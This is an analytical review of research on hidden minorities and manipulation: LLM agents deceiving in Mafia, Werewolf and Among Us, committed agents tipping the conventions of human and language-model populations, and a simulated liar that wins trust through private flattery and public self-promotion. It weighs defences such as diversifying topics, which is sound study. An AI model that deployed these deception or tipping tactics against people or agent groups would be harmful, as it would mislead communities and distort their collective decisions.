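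Impostors often avoid outright lies. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between language-model agents and found that deception mostly took the form of equivocation. It increased when players were under social pressure but rarely improved the deceivers' chance of winning.

The most useful variation for questions about distraction adds a third side. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) uses ten players: six villagers, a Doctor who can protect someone each night, two werewolves and a Jester, who wins only if the others vote him out. Three models played 20 games each. The Jester won 55% of the 60 games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. (The abstract gives the Jester 60–70%, but the rates for individual models and conditions range from 30% to 70%, each based on ten games.) When Mittal replaced the Jester with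 another villager in games played by GPT-4.1, the villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35% of the matching games with a Jester.

With two wolves among ten players, random voting and a night kill before the first vote, the wolves should win about 70% of games, ignoring the Doctor. GPT-4.1's wolves won none. They must have been easy to spot, and villagers did very well by voting for the most suspicious player until someone had a reason to look suspicious on purpose.

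The Jester's win rate alone doesn't establish Mittal's interpretation that the Jester succeeds because players fail to reason about each other's motives. If villagers always identified the three suspicious players but couldn't tell which was the Jester, and voted them out in random order, they would eliminate the Jester before the second wolf in two games out of three, however well they reasoned. The villagers may also have had little evidence to reason from. A judge model that read the transcripts identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, while guessing among the four roles would give 25%.

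The wolves' behaviour is better evidence. They knew who their partner was and had been warned in their instructions that a suspicious player might be the Jester. Yet GPT-4.1's wolves helped vote the Jester out on the first day in 60–70% of games, and so lost immediately.

It is unclear how long such weaknesses will last as models improve. In O'Gara's murder mystery, the more advanced model was the better killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because it argued better. In Mini-Mafia, larger models did not consistently do better. Most of the models in these studies are well behind current ones, so the rankings are already out of date.

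The software around a model may also matter. MindGames Arena, a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, drew 944 submissions from 76 teams, according to *MINDGAMES* (2026). *Revac* (Arya and Anish, 2026) describes the agent that won the social-deduction track. It keeps a profile of each player, maps who has accused and defended whom, and adjusts its tone to the situation. Such records help only if players' behavior gives clues to their roles. They would be useless in the mathematical game, where mafiosi talk and vote exactly as citizens do. Arya and Anish attribute "human-level performance" to structured memory and adaptive communication, but winning a contest between agents doesn't show that the agent plays at a human level, or which component was responsible for the win. The competition's two social-deduction divisions also ranked agents differently, partly because the agents faced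 different opponents.

### How far the analogy with AI manipulation goes

Like the 50 covert accounts in the town below the dam, the mafia players in Mafia are a hidden minority who coordinate with each other. Most of the game's other rules fit the town badly.

Roles in Mafia are fixed. A citizen whom the mafia has fooled is still a citizen, and still wins if the mafiosi go. In the town, a resident who takes up the parking quarrel starts to spread it, and removing all 50 accounts would not bring her attention back to the dam. Simulations of persuasion or distraction need people who can change, and hidden-role games leave that out. (Betrayal games such as So Long Sucker let alliances shift, but they involve no hidden enemy.)

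Everyone in Mafia also knows how many enemies there are. Each person the detective clears therefore makes the rest more suspect, and the group knows when to stop looking. The town's moderators don't know whether they have 50 fake accounts or none. Suppose they use a test that catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 5% of residents. With 50 fake accounts and 1,000 residents, it flags 45 fakes and 50 residents. With no fakes, it still flags 50 residents, and a moderator who assumes an infiltration will ban them.

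The forced vote is easier to fix. Under it, an extra ally can oddly hurt its own side, and real communities can usually wait for better evidence. Mittal's game already lets players wait, since a day ends without an exile unless a strict majority agrees on one.

The worst mismatch is that the majority in Mafia can only eliminate people. The residents win if they collect 600 signatures, even if they never identify a fake account. A game whose only defence is accusation will make catching liars seem more valuable than it is, and it leaves out the option of ignoring them and getting on with the petition. Among Us comes closer, because its crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks.

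Migdał suggests that high-stakes corruption, terrorism and illegal opposition may follow a similar process, and Braverman and colleagues mention soldiers, insurgents and citizens in a war. These cases also involve a hidden minority, but people in them change sides, and nobody knows how many are on each side. A small closed group with an infiltrator, such as a resistance cell with a police informer, is a better match. Its membership is nearly fixed, and the main remedy is expulsion. The informer can also remove members one at a time by having them arrested, and the mafia's power comes from doing the same to players at night. Covert accounts on a forum have no equally strong way to remove residents, though harassment that drives them away would have a similar effect.

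The detective's list of cleared citizens may transfer better than the square-root result. In Mafia the cleared citizens still have to vote the mafiosi out, but a list of genuine members can be useful even where nobody is expelled. If the town had a trustworthy way to confirm which accounts belonged to real residents, those residents could organise the petition among themselves, without the fake accounts. The language-model games suggest that the plan's weakest point would be its reliance on the person who vouches for the list to speak up and on the others to believe it.

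## How large must a committed minority be to tip a population?

People in models of social convention can change sides, unlike the citizens in Mafia. Researchers use these models to look for the tipping threshold, the share of the population that a minority of committed agents must reach to make everyone else switch.

The required size varies widely between simulations. In one, a single committed person among 327 overturned a convention, while another required a committed majority of two-thirds. Much of the variation comes from how the other people respond to what they hear.

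### The naming game

The naming game models how a population settles on a shared word with nobody in charge. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, used a version with two competing words, A and B. Each person knows A, B or both. At every step the program picks a random speaker and a random listener:

- The speaker says a word they know, choosing at random if they know both.
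- If the listener already knows that word, both people keep it and forget the other one.
- If the listener doesn't know it, the listener adds it and now knows both.

Suppose a committed agent says A to Ben, who knows only B. Ben now knows both words. If the next word he hears is B, he forgets A and knows only B again. If it is A, he forgets B, and the minority has converted him.

At the start, a share p of the population is committed to A and everyone else knows only B. Let a be the share of people who aren't committed and know only A, b the share who know only B, and c the share who know both, so that a + b + c + p = 1. In a very large population where anyone can meet anyone, random luck averages out and two "mean-field" equations describe the changes:

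da/dt = −ab + c² + ac + (3/2)pc

db/dt = −ab + c² + bc − pb

The committed agents appear only in the last term of each equation. They turn people who know only B into people who know both words, at the rate pb, and people who know both into people who know only A, at the rate (3/2)pc. Two-thirds of the conversions to A happen when the committed agent speaks, and the rest when the other person says A to a committed agent. The remaining terms cover meetings between ordinary people. For example, c² is the effect of two people who know both words meeting and agreeing on one.

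With 5% committed, solving the equations gives a population that hardly moves. About 89% still know only B, 6% know both and under 1% have converted. As p rises, the old word loses ground slowly until 65% know only B. Then it collapses to zero, at

p = 5/2 − (3/2)(∛(5 + √24) − 1)² − (3/2)(∛(5 − √24) − 1)² ≈ 0.098

This is the well-known 10% threshold. When the committed minority is just below it, people who learn A mostly hear B again before a second A can convert them. Once the minority passes the threshold, enough people know both words, and so say A half the time, to start converting one another.

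In a finite population, the committed agents always win eventually, because chance can bring everyone else to A, and once everyone holds A, nobody switches back. Xie and colleagues found that the time this takes grows exponentially with population size below the threshold, but only logarithmically above it. The 10% figure therefore separates quick takeovers from ones that would take impractically long in a large population. A small or very long simulation can still record a takeover below 10%.

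The threshold depends on the rules of the game. If only the listener updates, it falls to about 7%, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). This makes sense because in the original game the speaker updates too, so a person who knows both words forgets A after saying B to one of the many B users. When people differ in how committed they are, the threshold lies between 10% and 40%, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017).

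The existence of a threshold seems more robust than its location. In *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) added two adjustable parameters to the game and still found a critical minority size, with fast consensus above it and exponentially slow consensus below.

*Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) includes a simulation in which a single committed person tips a population of 327. In the model, people talk in groups on a real social network, and a parameter sets how readily they accept the group's agreement. The run illustrates one chosen value of that parameter, so it doesn't show that lone activists usually succeed.

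### A test with people

Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online for *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed them a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Both won 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though their totals could not fall below zero. Every group settled on one name, even though nobody knew how large the group was or earned anything for group-wide agreement.

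Confederates of the researchers then all began typing the same new name, such as "Mary", and kept doing so until the end. Participants couldn't tell the confederates from anyone else.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the players, the new name failed. On average, only 6% of the other players were using it in the final round. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the other players were using it by the end. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. One of the failed groups had just one fewer confederate than a group that succeeded.

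The experiment had only ten groups, and one confederate in a group of 24 changes the minority's share by about four percentage points, so it could not have located the threshold much more precisely. It is still good evidence against a 10% threshold in this setting. In Xie and colleagues' game, a minority of 21% should win quickly.

### What separates 10% from 25%

The theoretical model in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola and colleagues, 2018) is the naming game of Xie and colleagues with a different decision rule. People remember the last M words they heard and say the most common one. The table shows how much the change in decision rule matters.

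| How people who aren't committed choose a word | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| At random from the words they know; speaker and listener update | 9.8% |
| The same, but only the listener updates | about 7% |
| The commonest of the last 12 words heard | 24.2% |
| The commonest of the last 100 words heard | 40% |
| Based on the last 12, but the new word pays twice as much | under 10% |

The size of the minority needed depends mostly on how much people remember. In the original game, Ben can start saying A after hearing it once. If he remembers his last twelve interactions (M = 12), he must have heard A in at least seven of them. The chance of that is about 1 in 20,000 if 10% of the people he meets say A, and about 1 in 70 if 25% do. At 25%, a few people therefore switch early, which makes A more common for everyone else.

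Centola and colleagues estimated M from earlier experiments on the same platform, so they predicted a tipping point near 25% before running the test. This makes the agreement between model and experiment more convincing than if they had fitted the model to the results afterward. A memory of about 12 also correctly predicted 80% of participants' choices.

**Payoffs** explain the difference between the two figures only indirectly. Both names paid the same in the experiment, so nobody had a financial reason to prefer one. But the money gave people a reason to guess what their next partner would say, whereas people in the original game say any word they know. Unequal payoffs would change the threshold directly. If the new name paid double, Ben should switch once he has heard it five times in twelve instead of seven.

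Group size explains almost none of the gap. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, the threshold stays at 24.2% for populations from 1,000 to 100,000, and smaller groups only make it less sharp.

Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be universal. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues showed experimentally in 2021 that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point. In a new setting, predicting the tipping point from such features seems better than applying either percentage.

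### Bystanders who help the majority

In the naming game, the committed minority wins by converting persuadable people. Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011), in *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*, found conditions in which persuadable individuals protect the majority instead.

Couzin and colleagues simulated animals that move together and must choose between two targets. Six individuals preferred one target and five the other. When the five had much stronger preferences, the group usually chose their target. When the simulation also included individuals with no preference, who followed their neighbours, the majority regained control. This effect peaked and then slowly faded as the number of uninformed individuals grew, because noise eventually overwhelmed both preferences.

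They tested the prediction on golden shiners, a schooling fish with a natural preference for yellow. They trained six fish to swim to a blue target and five to a yellow one, then added 0, 5 or 10 untrained fish, running 18 trials for each number. With no untrained fish, the yellow minority determined the school's choice. The more untrained fish there were, the more often the blue majority won (p = 0.018). When the majority was trained to yellow instead, it won 72% of trials and the untrained fish made no detectable difference.

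The two results are compatible. In the naming game, nobody in the majority has any convictions, so they drift towards the committed minority, whose members never change their view. In Couzin and colleagues' model, both sides have convictions, and followers reinforce whichever side looks more numerous to them, which reduces the advantage of being stubborn.

In the town below the dam, residents who care about neither the dam nor parking could therefore help keep the dam on the agenda, as long as most of the people they see are talking about it. Fifty accounts that each post as much as twenty residents would undermine that. Couzin and colleagues stress that the same mechanism inhibits any strong minority preference, whatever its merits, which would include that of an engineer who is the first to know that the dam is unsafe.

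### Populations of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language models played a naming game. Two agents at a time each picked a letter from a list, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt included its last few rounds, usually five, but no information that the agent belonged to a population. Groups of 24 agents converged on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

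The letters were not equally likely to win, even when the agents had no initial preference. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, chose between Q and M almost evenly in its first round, but its choices became lopsided after two failed matches. An agent that had played M and then Q, and met the other letter both times, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this accumulate as agents interact, and most runs end on the "strong" letter, which testing one agent with an empty memory would not reveal.

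Ashery and colleagues let a population settle on one letter, then added committed agents who always played the other. The share needed to flip the population ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B. In Llama 3.1 populations, a consensus on the letter the models favoured less collapsed without any committed agents. Differences between the models do not account for the whole range, because the 2% figure amounts to one committed agent among 48, and the agents in that population remembered three rounds rather than five. Still, the results range from zero to a clear majority, so it is hard to give a single threshold for language models in general.

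De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, offer the clearest explanation of such differences. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from immigration policy to cats versus dogs. At each step, one agent saw a list of what every other agent supported and stated its own choice. It had no memory and no incentive to agree. For almost every model and pair, one curve described the probability of choosing opinion A:

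P(A) = ½ · (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the balance of opinion the agent sees, from −1 (everyone supports B) to +1 (everyone supports A). The number β measures conformity, meaning how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its built-in bias towards A. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the agent picks A 60% of the time when the others are evenly split. When all the others support B, it picks A only 3% of the time, because conformity outweighs its bias.

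A population can therefore stay stuck on an opinion that its members would not choose if both opinions started with equal support. This requires β above 1 and a bias below a limit that grows with β and is about 0.27 when β = 2. These conditions held for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with the Gemini model and 30% with the GPT model.

De Marzo and colleagues extended the formula to include stubborn agents. The thresholds below come from solving the extended formula for a population settled on B, with stubborn supporters of A, using illustrative values of β and h.

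| Conformity (β) | Bias towards A (h) | Stubborn agents needed per 100 ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.1 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 19 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 28 |
| 3 | 0 | 32 |

With β at 2, moving the bias from +0.1 to −0.1 raises the requirement from 11 to 28, so the threshold depends on the opinion as well as the model. If the bias towards A exceeds the limit, no stubborn agents are needed, much as happened with Llama 3.1's weak letter. Stronger conformity makes the existing consensus harder to overturn but also helps the new one last. In all four rows, the population would stay with A after the stubborn agents left.

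De Marzo and colleagues tipped a population of 50 Gemma agents that had settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". They added 35 stubborn agents for the opposite view, and the population did not switch back when those agents were later removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. They report that fewer than 10% adversarial agents are sometimes enough to tip groups of 50 or more, but this figure describes cases favourable to tipping. In the gender demonstration, the 35 stubborn agents made up 41% of the total.

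The word "misalignment" in the title is also too strong. It means that a group has settled on the opposite of what its members lean towards, whether the choice is harmful or as harmless as preferring dogs to cats. The agents answered with their reasoning switched off or set to a minimum, and they saw lists of opinions without any arguments. Agents that could reason more or see arguments might conform more or less.

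A related study in *Science Advances* measured conformity alone. According to ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, researchers gave agents from ten Claude, GPT and Llama models a choice between two meaningless options and showed them what the others had chosen. The same mathematical law fitted every model, and the models differed only in how strongly they followed the majority. That strength limits how large a group can become before agreement is very unlikely. The limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus at 1,000, the largest size tested.

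More capable models generally stayed in agreement in larger groups. If that trend has continued in newer models, their populations may be harder to tip and, once tipped, harder to return to their original position. The study had no committed minority, so it doesn't test this directly. Agreement also isn't a sign of good judgement. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes follow-up work suggesting that the same mechanism leads models to adopt wrong answers.

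### Tipping by way of a third option

If the threshold depends on the pair of options, a minority might do better by moving the population in two steps. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Indirect tipping*, using naming games with four openly available models. They used a mean-field model, which they had checked against simulations, to estimate the threshold for every ordered pair of words in a set.

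The thresholds depended heavily on the direction of the change. In populations of a DeepSeek model, 3% committed agents could move everyone from one word to another, but the reverse took over 63%. For another pair of words, the figures were 21% and 29%. Some changes happened spontaneously, and others were impossible with a committed group of any size. Thresholds also rose or fell as populations grew, then levelled off, whereas population size had no effect in Centola and colleagues' model.

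Going through an intermediate word sometimes lowered the size of the minority needed, avoided the need for a majority, or made it possible to establish a word that no direct campaign could. But fewer than 10% of the two-step routes required less total commitment than the direct one. Such shortcuts were rarer than they would have been if the same thresholds had been shuffled at random among the pairs.

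Committed agents could sometimes succeed with a smaller minority by briefly promoting a third word, then switching to their real target. In one example with a Qwen population, this took 14% of the population, while a direct campaign needed 17%. Such opportunities existed for fewer than one in five transitions. In three of the four models, switching too late left the population stuck on the third word in roughly 40–50% of the cases where an opportunity existed.

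Flint and colleagues conclude that testing a population only against direct challenges can understate how vulnerable it is, and this follows from their results. It is less clear how often an attacker could exploit that vulnerability, because finding a good route required a complete map of the thresholds, and an attacker would have to build one for the target population.

### Stubbornness, strategy and interests

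In almost all of these studies, the committed agents don't look for influential people, change their message or stop when it isn't working. Even in the two-step campaigns, the researchers chose the steps and the agents just repeated the word assigned for each one. An operator that plans could need fewer accounts than the threshold suggests. It could also need more if residents learn to recognise its accounts, since agents in the naming game never discount a speaker for being stubborn.

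People in these models also lose little by switching. Xie and colleagues say that their model suits opinions people can change without much loss. In the human experiment, a group that moved to "Mary" was soon earning 10 cents a match again, so the players' losses were temporary. Centola and colleagues simulated people who prefer the established convention, and found that the minority had to be only marginally larger. But those people still gained from matching whatever most others did. The residents below the dam have no such gain, because the dam is no safer however many of them agree that parking matters more. This gives them a reason to hold out that no player in a naming game has.

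However, the accounts in the town don't have to convert anyone. Centola and colleagues suggest that their findings could apply to the "50 Cent Party", people whom the Chinese government has encouraged to post anonymously in ways that distract from collective grievances. But their experiment measured only whether people adopt a new name. If 620 residents would otherwise have signed the petition, distracting 21 of them leaves it short of the 600 signatures it needs. A minority far below any tipping threshold might manage that, but in a simulation that records only whether the whole population switched, it would look like a failure for the minority.

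## Can one strategic source capture a network's attention?

Committed agents in the naming game repeat one word to whomever they meet. A strategic source also chooses its audience and subject, so it might capture a population with far fewer accounts. *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik et al., 2026) tested the extreme case of a single liar among 50 agents. In the type of network most like real acquaintance networks, the liar often finished with a nearly perfect reputation for honesty. Its reputation collapsed when the other agents chose their topics at random.

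### A game of gossip

The simulation extends the Reputation Game, which *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2021) introduced for groups of three to five agents. The agents talk only about how honest each of them is. Each agent has a fixed honesty between 0 and 1, which is the share of its statements that are sincere, and tries to appear honest to the others.

In each round, every agent starts one conversation. About half of these conversations are private, with two agents exchanging views on a third agent or on one of themselves. In the rest, the agent broadcasts to several listeners, who don't reply.

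Agents prefer familiar partners and familiar topics. One agent's acquaintance with another is the number of messages it has received from that agent plus the number it has received about that agent. The chance of choosing someone is proportional to

acquaintance^k

where k, which the model calls shyness, is about 3.2 for ordinary agents. An agent is therefore about nine times as likely to choose somebody who is twice as familiar.

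This rule favours self-promotion. When an agent broadcasts about itself, each listener's acquaintance with it rises by two, once because it sent the message and once because the message was about it. Suppose Ana has heard ten messages from each of four neighbours, each message about a different person, and ten messages from a self-promoter about itself. Her acquaintance is 10 with each neighbour, 20 with the self-promoter and 1 with each of the 40 people her neighbours mentioned. She makes the self-promoter her next topic 69% of the time, compared with 20% if k were 1.

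Each agent stores its belief about another agent's honesty x as two numbers, μ for honest statements and λ for lies. These define a beta distribution, proportional to x^μ · (1 − x)^λ, whose mean is the other agent's reputation:

x̄ = (μ + 1) / (μ + λ + 2)

With no information, x̄ = 0.5. Three honest statements and one lie give 4/6 = 0.67.

A lying agent estimates what its listener already believes and departs from it only a little. In 10% of lies the speaker also gives off a "tell", like a blush, which never accompanies an honest statement. The listener then works out the probability that the message was honest:

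P = 1 / (1 + R · (1/x̄ − 1))

Here x̄ is the speaker's reputation with the listener, and R measures how strongly the message's features point to a lie. A tell makes R infinite, so P = 0. A confession, meaning a statement about oneself that is worse than what the listener already thought, makes R = 0, so P = 1. In all other cases

R = 0.9 · s²/2

The 0.9 is the chance that a lie shows no tell. The surprise s is how much believing the message would change the listener's beliefs, divided by the median of the listener's last ten surprises. Enßlin and colleagues derive s²/2 from assumed distributions of surprise for honest and dishonest messages, and call that assumption ad hoc.

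| Speaker's reputation | Surprise | Chance the listener gives that the message is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 69% |

A trusted speaker can thus be as credible as a stranger while saying something three times as surprising. The listener adds to μ and λ roughly in line with P, so a liar who stays close to what people already think earns credit for honesty with most of its lies.

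A tell does little damage to an established reputation. One tell lowers a stranger's reputation from 0.5 to 0.33, but lowers that of an agent with 20 honest statements only from 0.95 to 0.91.

### The liar's strategy

Kainz and colleagues gave the 50 agents honesties evenly spaced from 0 to 100%, and replaced the least honest one with a "mass-influencing agent", which always lies. In private, it seeks out agents with low reputations and flatters them. They come to see it as a friend, and since they lie often, they spread flattering reports about it. In public, it seeks out agents with high reputations and praises itself. It chooses whom to address regardless of how well it knows them, and its broadcasts reach five or six listeners on average, while an ordinary agent's reach about three.

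The liar faced three kinds of network, all of which emerge from the agents' choices. In the small-world network, agents form small groups with short routes between them. Raising k to 10 produces something like a ring, in which most agents talk to only a couple of others. The third network is dense because agents choose partners regardless of how well they know them. For each network and each way of choosing topics, the team ran 100 simulations of 300 rounds. They also ran each network with the liar replaced by an ordinary agent that lied just as often but had no special strategy.

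| Network | Reputation of the ordinary liar, familiar topics | Reputation of the mass-influencing liar, familiar topics | Reputation of the mass-influencing liar, random topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | Around 0.4 | Often above 0.95, commonly above 0.6 | Around 0.1 |
| Ring | Around 0.4, occasionally near 1 | Sometimes near 1, often below 0.2 | Mostly low, around 0.2 |
| Dense | Around 0.4 | Mostly 0.5 to 0.95 | Around 0.1 |

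The small-world result comes from a feedback loop. Self-promotion makes the liar familiar, so others talk to it and about it more, which makes it even more familiar. Its listeners also repeat its claims to each other. The updating rule does not track whether two neighbours got their opinion from the same broadcast, so their reports can count as separate evidence.

In the ring, the liar must take part in roughly 60% of all conversations. Below that level, its reputation collapses because agents in the middle of long chains warn one another and rarely hear from the liar. In the dense network, it takes part in only about 11% of conversations, and its reputation grows slowly, if at all.

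In the small-world network, agents' opinions of a successful liar were unstable. Agents who thought it honest repeatedly lowered their opinion when they noticed a tell, then raised it again. Someone inside such a network would see a broad consensus, although many members had repeatedly doubted the liar.

Kainz and colleagues calculate reputation by adding up everyone's μ and λ before taking the mean, so agents who are very sure of their opinion count for more than they would in a simple average. Suppose five agents have a μ of 100 and a λ of 0 for the liar, while the other 44 have each seen one lie and nothing else. The combined reputation is 501/546 = 0.92, whereas the average of the 49 individual opinions is 0.40. A reputation above 0.95 therefore doesn't prove that most agents believe the liar. In the small-world network most of them probably do, since the runs there show little polarization.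 In the ring, high reputations came with high polarization, and only the agents near the liar thought well of it.

### Changing the subject

In the second condition, ordinary agents chose whom to talk about at random from all 50 agents. They chose conversation partners as before, so the liar could remain at the centre of the conversation in the small-world and ring networks. But its reputation fell to around 0.1 in the small-world and dense networks, and very high reputations no longer occurred in the ring.

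Agents pay less attention to the liar as a direct result of the rule, so this is not a discovery. An ordinary agent who picks a topic at random picks the liar 2% of the time. The agents' beliefs are more informative. If they had only stopped learning about the liar, its reputation would have stayed near the starting value of 0.5. A value of 0.1 means they had gathered a good deal of evidence against it, usually within the first 100 rounds.

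Kainz and colleagues explain that agents who discuss many topics learn which other agents to trust, which counteracts the echo chambers. The rules may provide a second reason. In a private exchange, the liar must reply on whatever topic its partner has chosen. When topics are random, it has to lie about agents its partner may know well, and the partner can notice the contradiction.

The defence doesn't require everyone to take part. In the small-world network, the liar's average reputation fell when only 25% of ordinary agents picked topics at random. Those agents had the more accurate opinions, but the others benefited too. The effect was weaker in the dense network. In the ring, the liar's average reputation was low whatever share of agents picked topics at random. The proposal is attractive because a reader could start diversifying without waiting for a platform to change its algorithm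 or for neighbours to join in.

However, random topics expose only the conspicuous liar. The ordinary liar is just as dishonest, but its reputation did not fall in the same way because most agents knew too little about it to move far from 0.5. Once the others diversified, an attacker that could change its strategy would therefore do better to drop its campaign and behave like the ordinary liar. The defence would still partly succeed, because a liar whom few agents know has little influence. But an operator with 50 accounts could make each one that inconspicuous and rely on their number. The simulation has only one malicious agent, so it cannot show whether diversifying would help against such a group.

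The larger problem for the town below the dam is that all topics in the game are equally important, so agents lose nothing by talking less about any one of them. The town's residents normally give the dam 40% of their attention, and the parking quarrel cuts this to 10%. If they chose among 50 local topics at random, the quarrel would no longer dominate, but the dam would get only 2% and they would still miss the deadline. Diversifying protects people from believing one dominant source, but resisting distraction requires nearly the opposite, a way to keep returning to the topic that matters.

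Kainz and colleagues acknowledge many of the model's simplifications. In real campaigns, many sources cooperate or compete, people's traits change, and institutions and news media supply information that gossip cannot. The model also leaves out moral convictions and social identity, and the researchers warn that attempts to broaden people's conversations have sometimes backfired when these were at stake. They call their results "conceptual mechanisms rather than direct empirical predictions" and leave open whether people would find it easy to diversify.

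### What if liars never blushed?

The tell is the least realistic part of the model because it is never wrong. Real operators can also remove their tells, and a simple filter would have done this for the fox8 accounts.

The tell reaches every other agent. Over 300 rounds, the mass-influencing agent starts about 150 private conversations and sends about 150 broadcasts. With five or six listeners per broadcast, it delivers nearly 1,000 messages, or about 20 to each of the other agents. Each of them therefore sees, on average, about two conclusive proofs of dishonesty, not counting the mass-influencing agent's replies in conversations that others start.

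Even a small error rate would weaken this evidence. If honest speakers blushed in 1% of their statements, a blush would be only ten times as likely with a lie as with an honest statement. Leaving surprise aside, a listener who saw a speaker with a reputation of 0.9 blush would put the chance that the speaker was honest at 47%, compared with 0% under the present rule.

In all the runs that Kainz and colleagues report, 10% of lies gave a tell, so these runs don't show how well the defence works without tells. For parameter studies, Kainz and colleagues refer to the 2021 paper and to *Simulating Reputation Dynamics and Their Manipulation* (2023). The most relevant evidence in the 2021 paper comes from runs in which a liar gave no tells.

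In one of them, Enßlin and colleagues let a mostly dishonest agent in a group of three lie without blushing. Its reputation ended only slightly higher than before. This small change doesn't show that tells matter little, because the agent was sincere 27% of the time and its confessions held its reputation back. The mass-influencing agent is never sincere, so without tells it would give its listeners almost no certain evidence.

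A separate set of runs is closer to a propaganda campaign. One agent repeatedly claimed, without ever blushing, to be extremely honest. Its audience was three agents who always told the truth and judged messages by surprise, as the agents in the later study do. When the three could not talk to each other, the two who were not already well disposed towards the propagandist at first trusted it even less. After five rounds this filter began to fail, because the median of their last ten surprises had risen. When a speaker has a reputation of 0.5, a claim four times as surprising as usual has a 12% chance of seeming honest. Once such claims are the norm, s falls to 1 and the chance rises to 69%. The initially most sceptical agent was affected most, because the claims surprised it most and so raised its median most. The propagandist's reputation eventually faded after its message stopped being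 new.

When the three agents could talk, two of them came to trust each other and distrust the propagandist. The third fell out with both and accepted the propaganda more than it had when isolated. All three came to distrust the propagandist only when one of them could also compare each message with what the speaker seemed to believe and to want others to believe.

So honest conversation can expose a liar who has no tells, though not reliably. Diversifying topics might also help without tells, because one propagandist can't easily shift the median if most of an agent's last ten messages concern other people. The defence would therefore probably keep some of its value, but the fall to 0.1 may depend heavily on the tells. Repeating both conditions with the tell in 5%, 1% and 0% of lies would show how much it does for this model.

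Without tells, agents would have to rely more on how much a statement surprises them, and surprise also counts against people who bring unwelcome news. In 100 runs with three ordinary agents, the most honest one was sincere 97% of the time, but its reputation averaged only about 0.65 and stayed near 0.33 in some runs. This agent said what it believed even when the others disagreed, while liars adapted their statements to their listeners. The engineer who reported on the dam could also be disbelieved.

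Enßlin and colleagues acknowledge that their testing was limited. Smaller values of the caution parameter, which the agents use in constructing lies, helped deceptive agents build a higher reputation, but the paper reports results only for a larger value. The main patterns persisted but weakened when the number of agents rose from three to five. Because the game is chaotic, the researchers treat its numerical results as possible scenarios, not as proof.

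### Reach matters more than cunning

The mass-influencing agent differs from an ordinary liar in its tactics, its larger audience and its disregard for acquaintance. To separate the effects of these differences, Kainz and colleagues ran 100 small-world simulations for each of the 16 combinations of four strategies, two audience sizes and acquaintance switched on or off.

Audience size mattered most. A larger audience gave the liar a more central position and usually a better reputation. With that audience, flattery alone and self-promotion alone each did worse than the ordinary strategy. Flattery failed in broadcasts because praise tailored to one listener sounded implausible to the others. A liar that constantly promoted itself became central, but it learned so little about other agents that it lied badly and they caught it more often. The liar gained the best reputation and the most central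 position when it flattered in private and promoted itself in public.

This is good evidence that the tactics complement each other in the model, but weaker evidence that either is useless alone. The single-tactic liars used their tactic both in private and in public, and none of the 16 combinations includes a liar that flatters in private and otherwise behaves normally. Group size also seems to matter, since a strategy built on flattery was the most successful of those tested in the original three-agent game.

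Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019), in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, came to a similar conclusion about reach with a very different model. Their agents have no opinions of one another and no memory beyond a short news feed. At each step, one agent either posts something new or reshares an item from its feed, and the post appears at the top of its followers' feeds. Older items drop out, so posts compete for a limited number of places.

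Each post has a quality, such as its truthfulness or originality, and a fitness, which is how appealing it looks. The chance that an account reshares a given post from its feed is proportional to the post's fitness. Human posts have equal quality and fitness. Bot posts have zero quality but can match or exceed human posts in fitness. Suppose a feed holds eight human posts with a fitness of 0.5 and two bot posts with a fitness of 0.9. The b

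 posts make up 20% of the feed but get 1.8/5.8 = 31% of the reshares.

The attackers can vary their infiltration, the chance that a human follows any given bot, and their deception, which raises the fitness, or appeal, of their posts. Lou and colleagues measured the average quality of the items circulating among humans, their diversity, and how well the network favoured good items over bad ones. In networks of 10,000 accounts, with 20 simulations per setting, all three measures fell sharply once infiltration passed about 1%. Beyond that point, increasing deception hardly changed the outcome.

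The 1% is the chance that a given person follows a given bot. It isn't a share of the population, so it isn't a tipping threshold like the 10% or 25% in studies of conventions. At 1% infiltration, people follow an average of 0.5 bots each if there are 50 bots, and 10 if there are 1,000. Some fall in average quality is also built into the model, because bot posts have zero quality by definition, so the real finding is that the drop is sudden.

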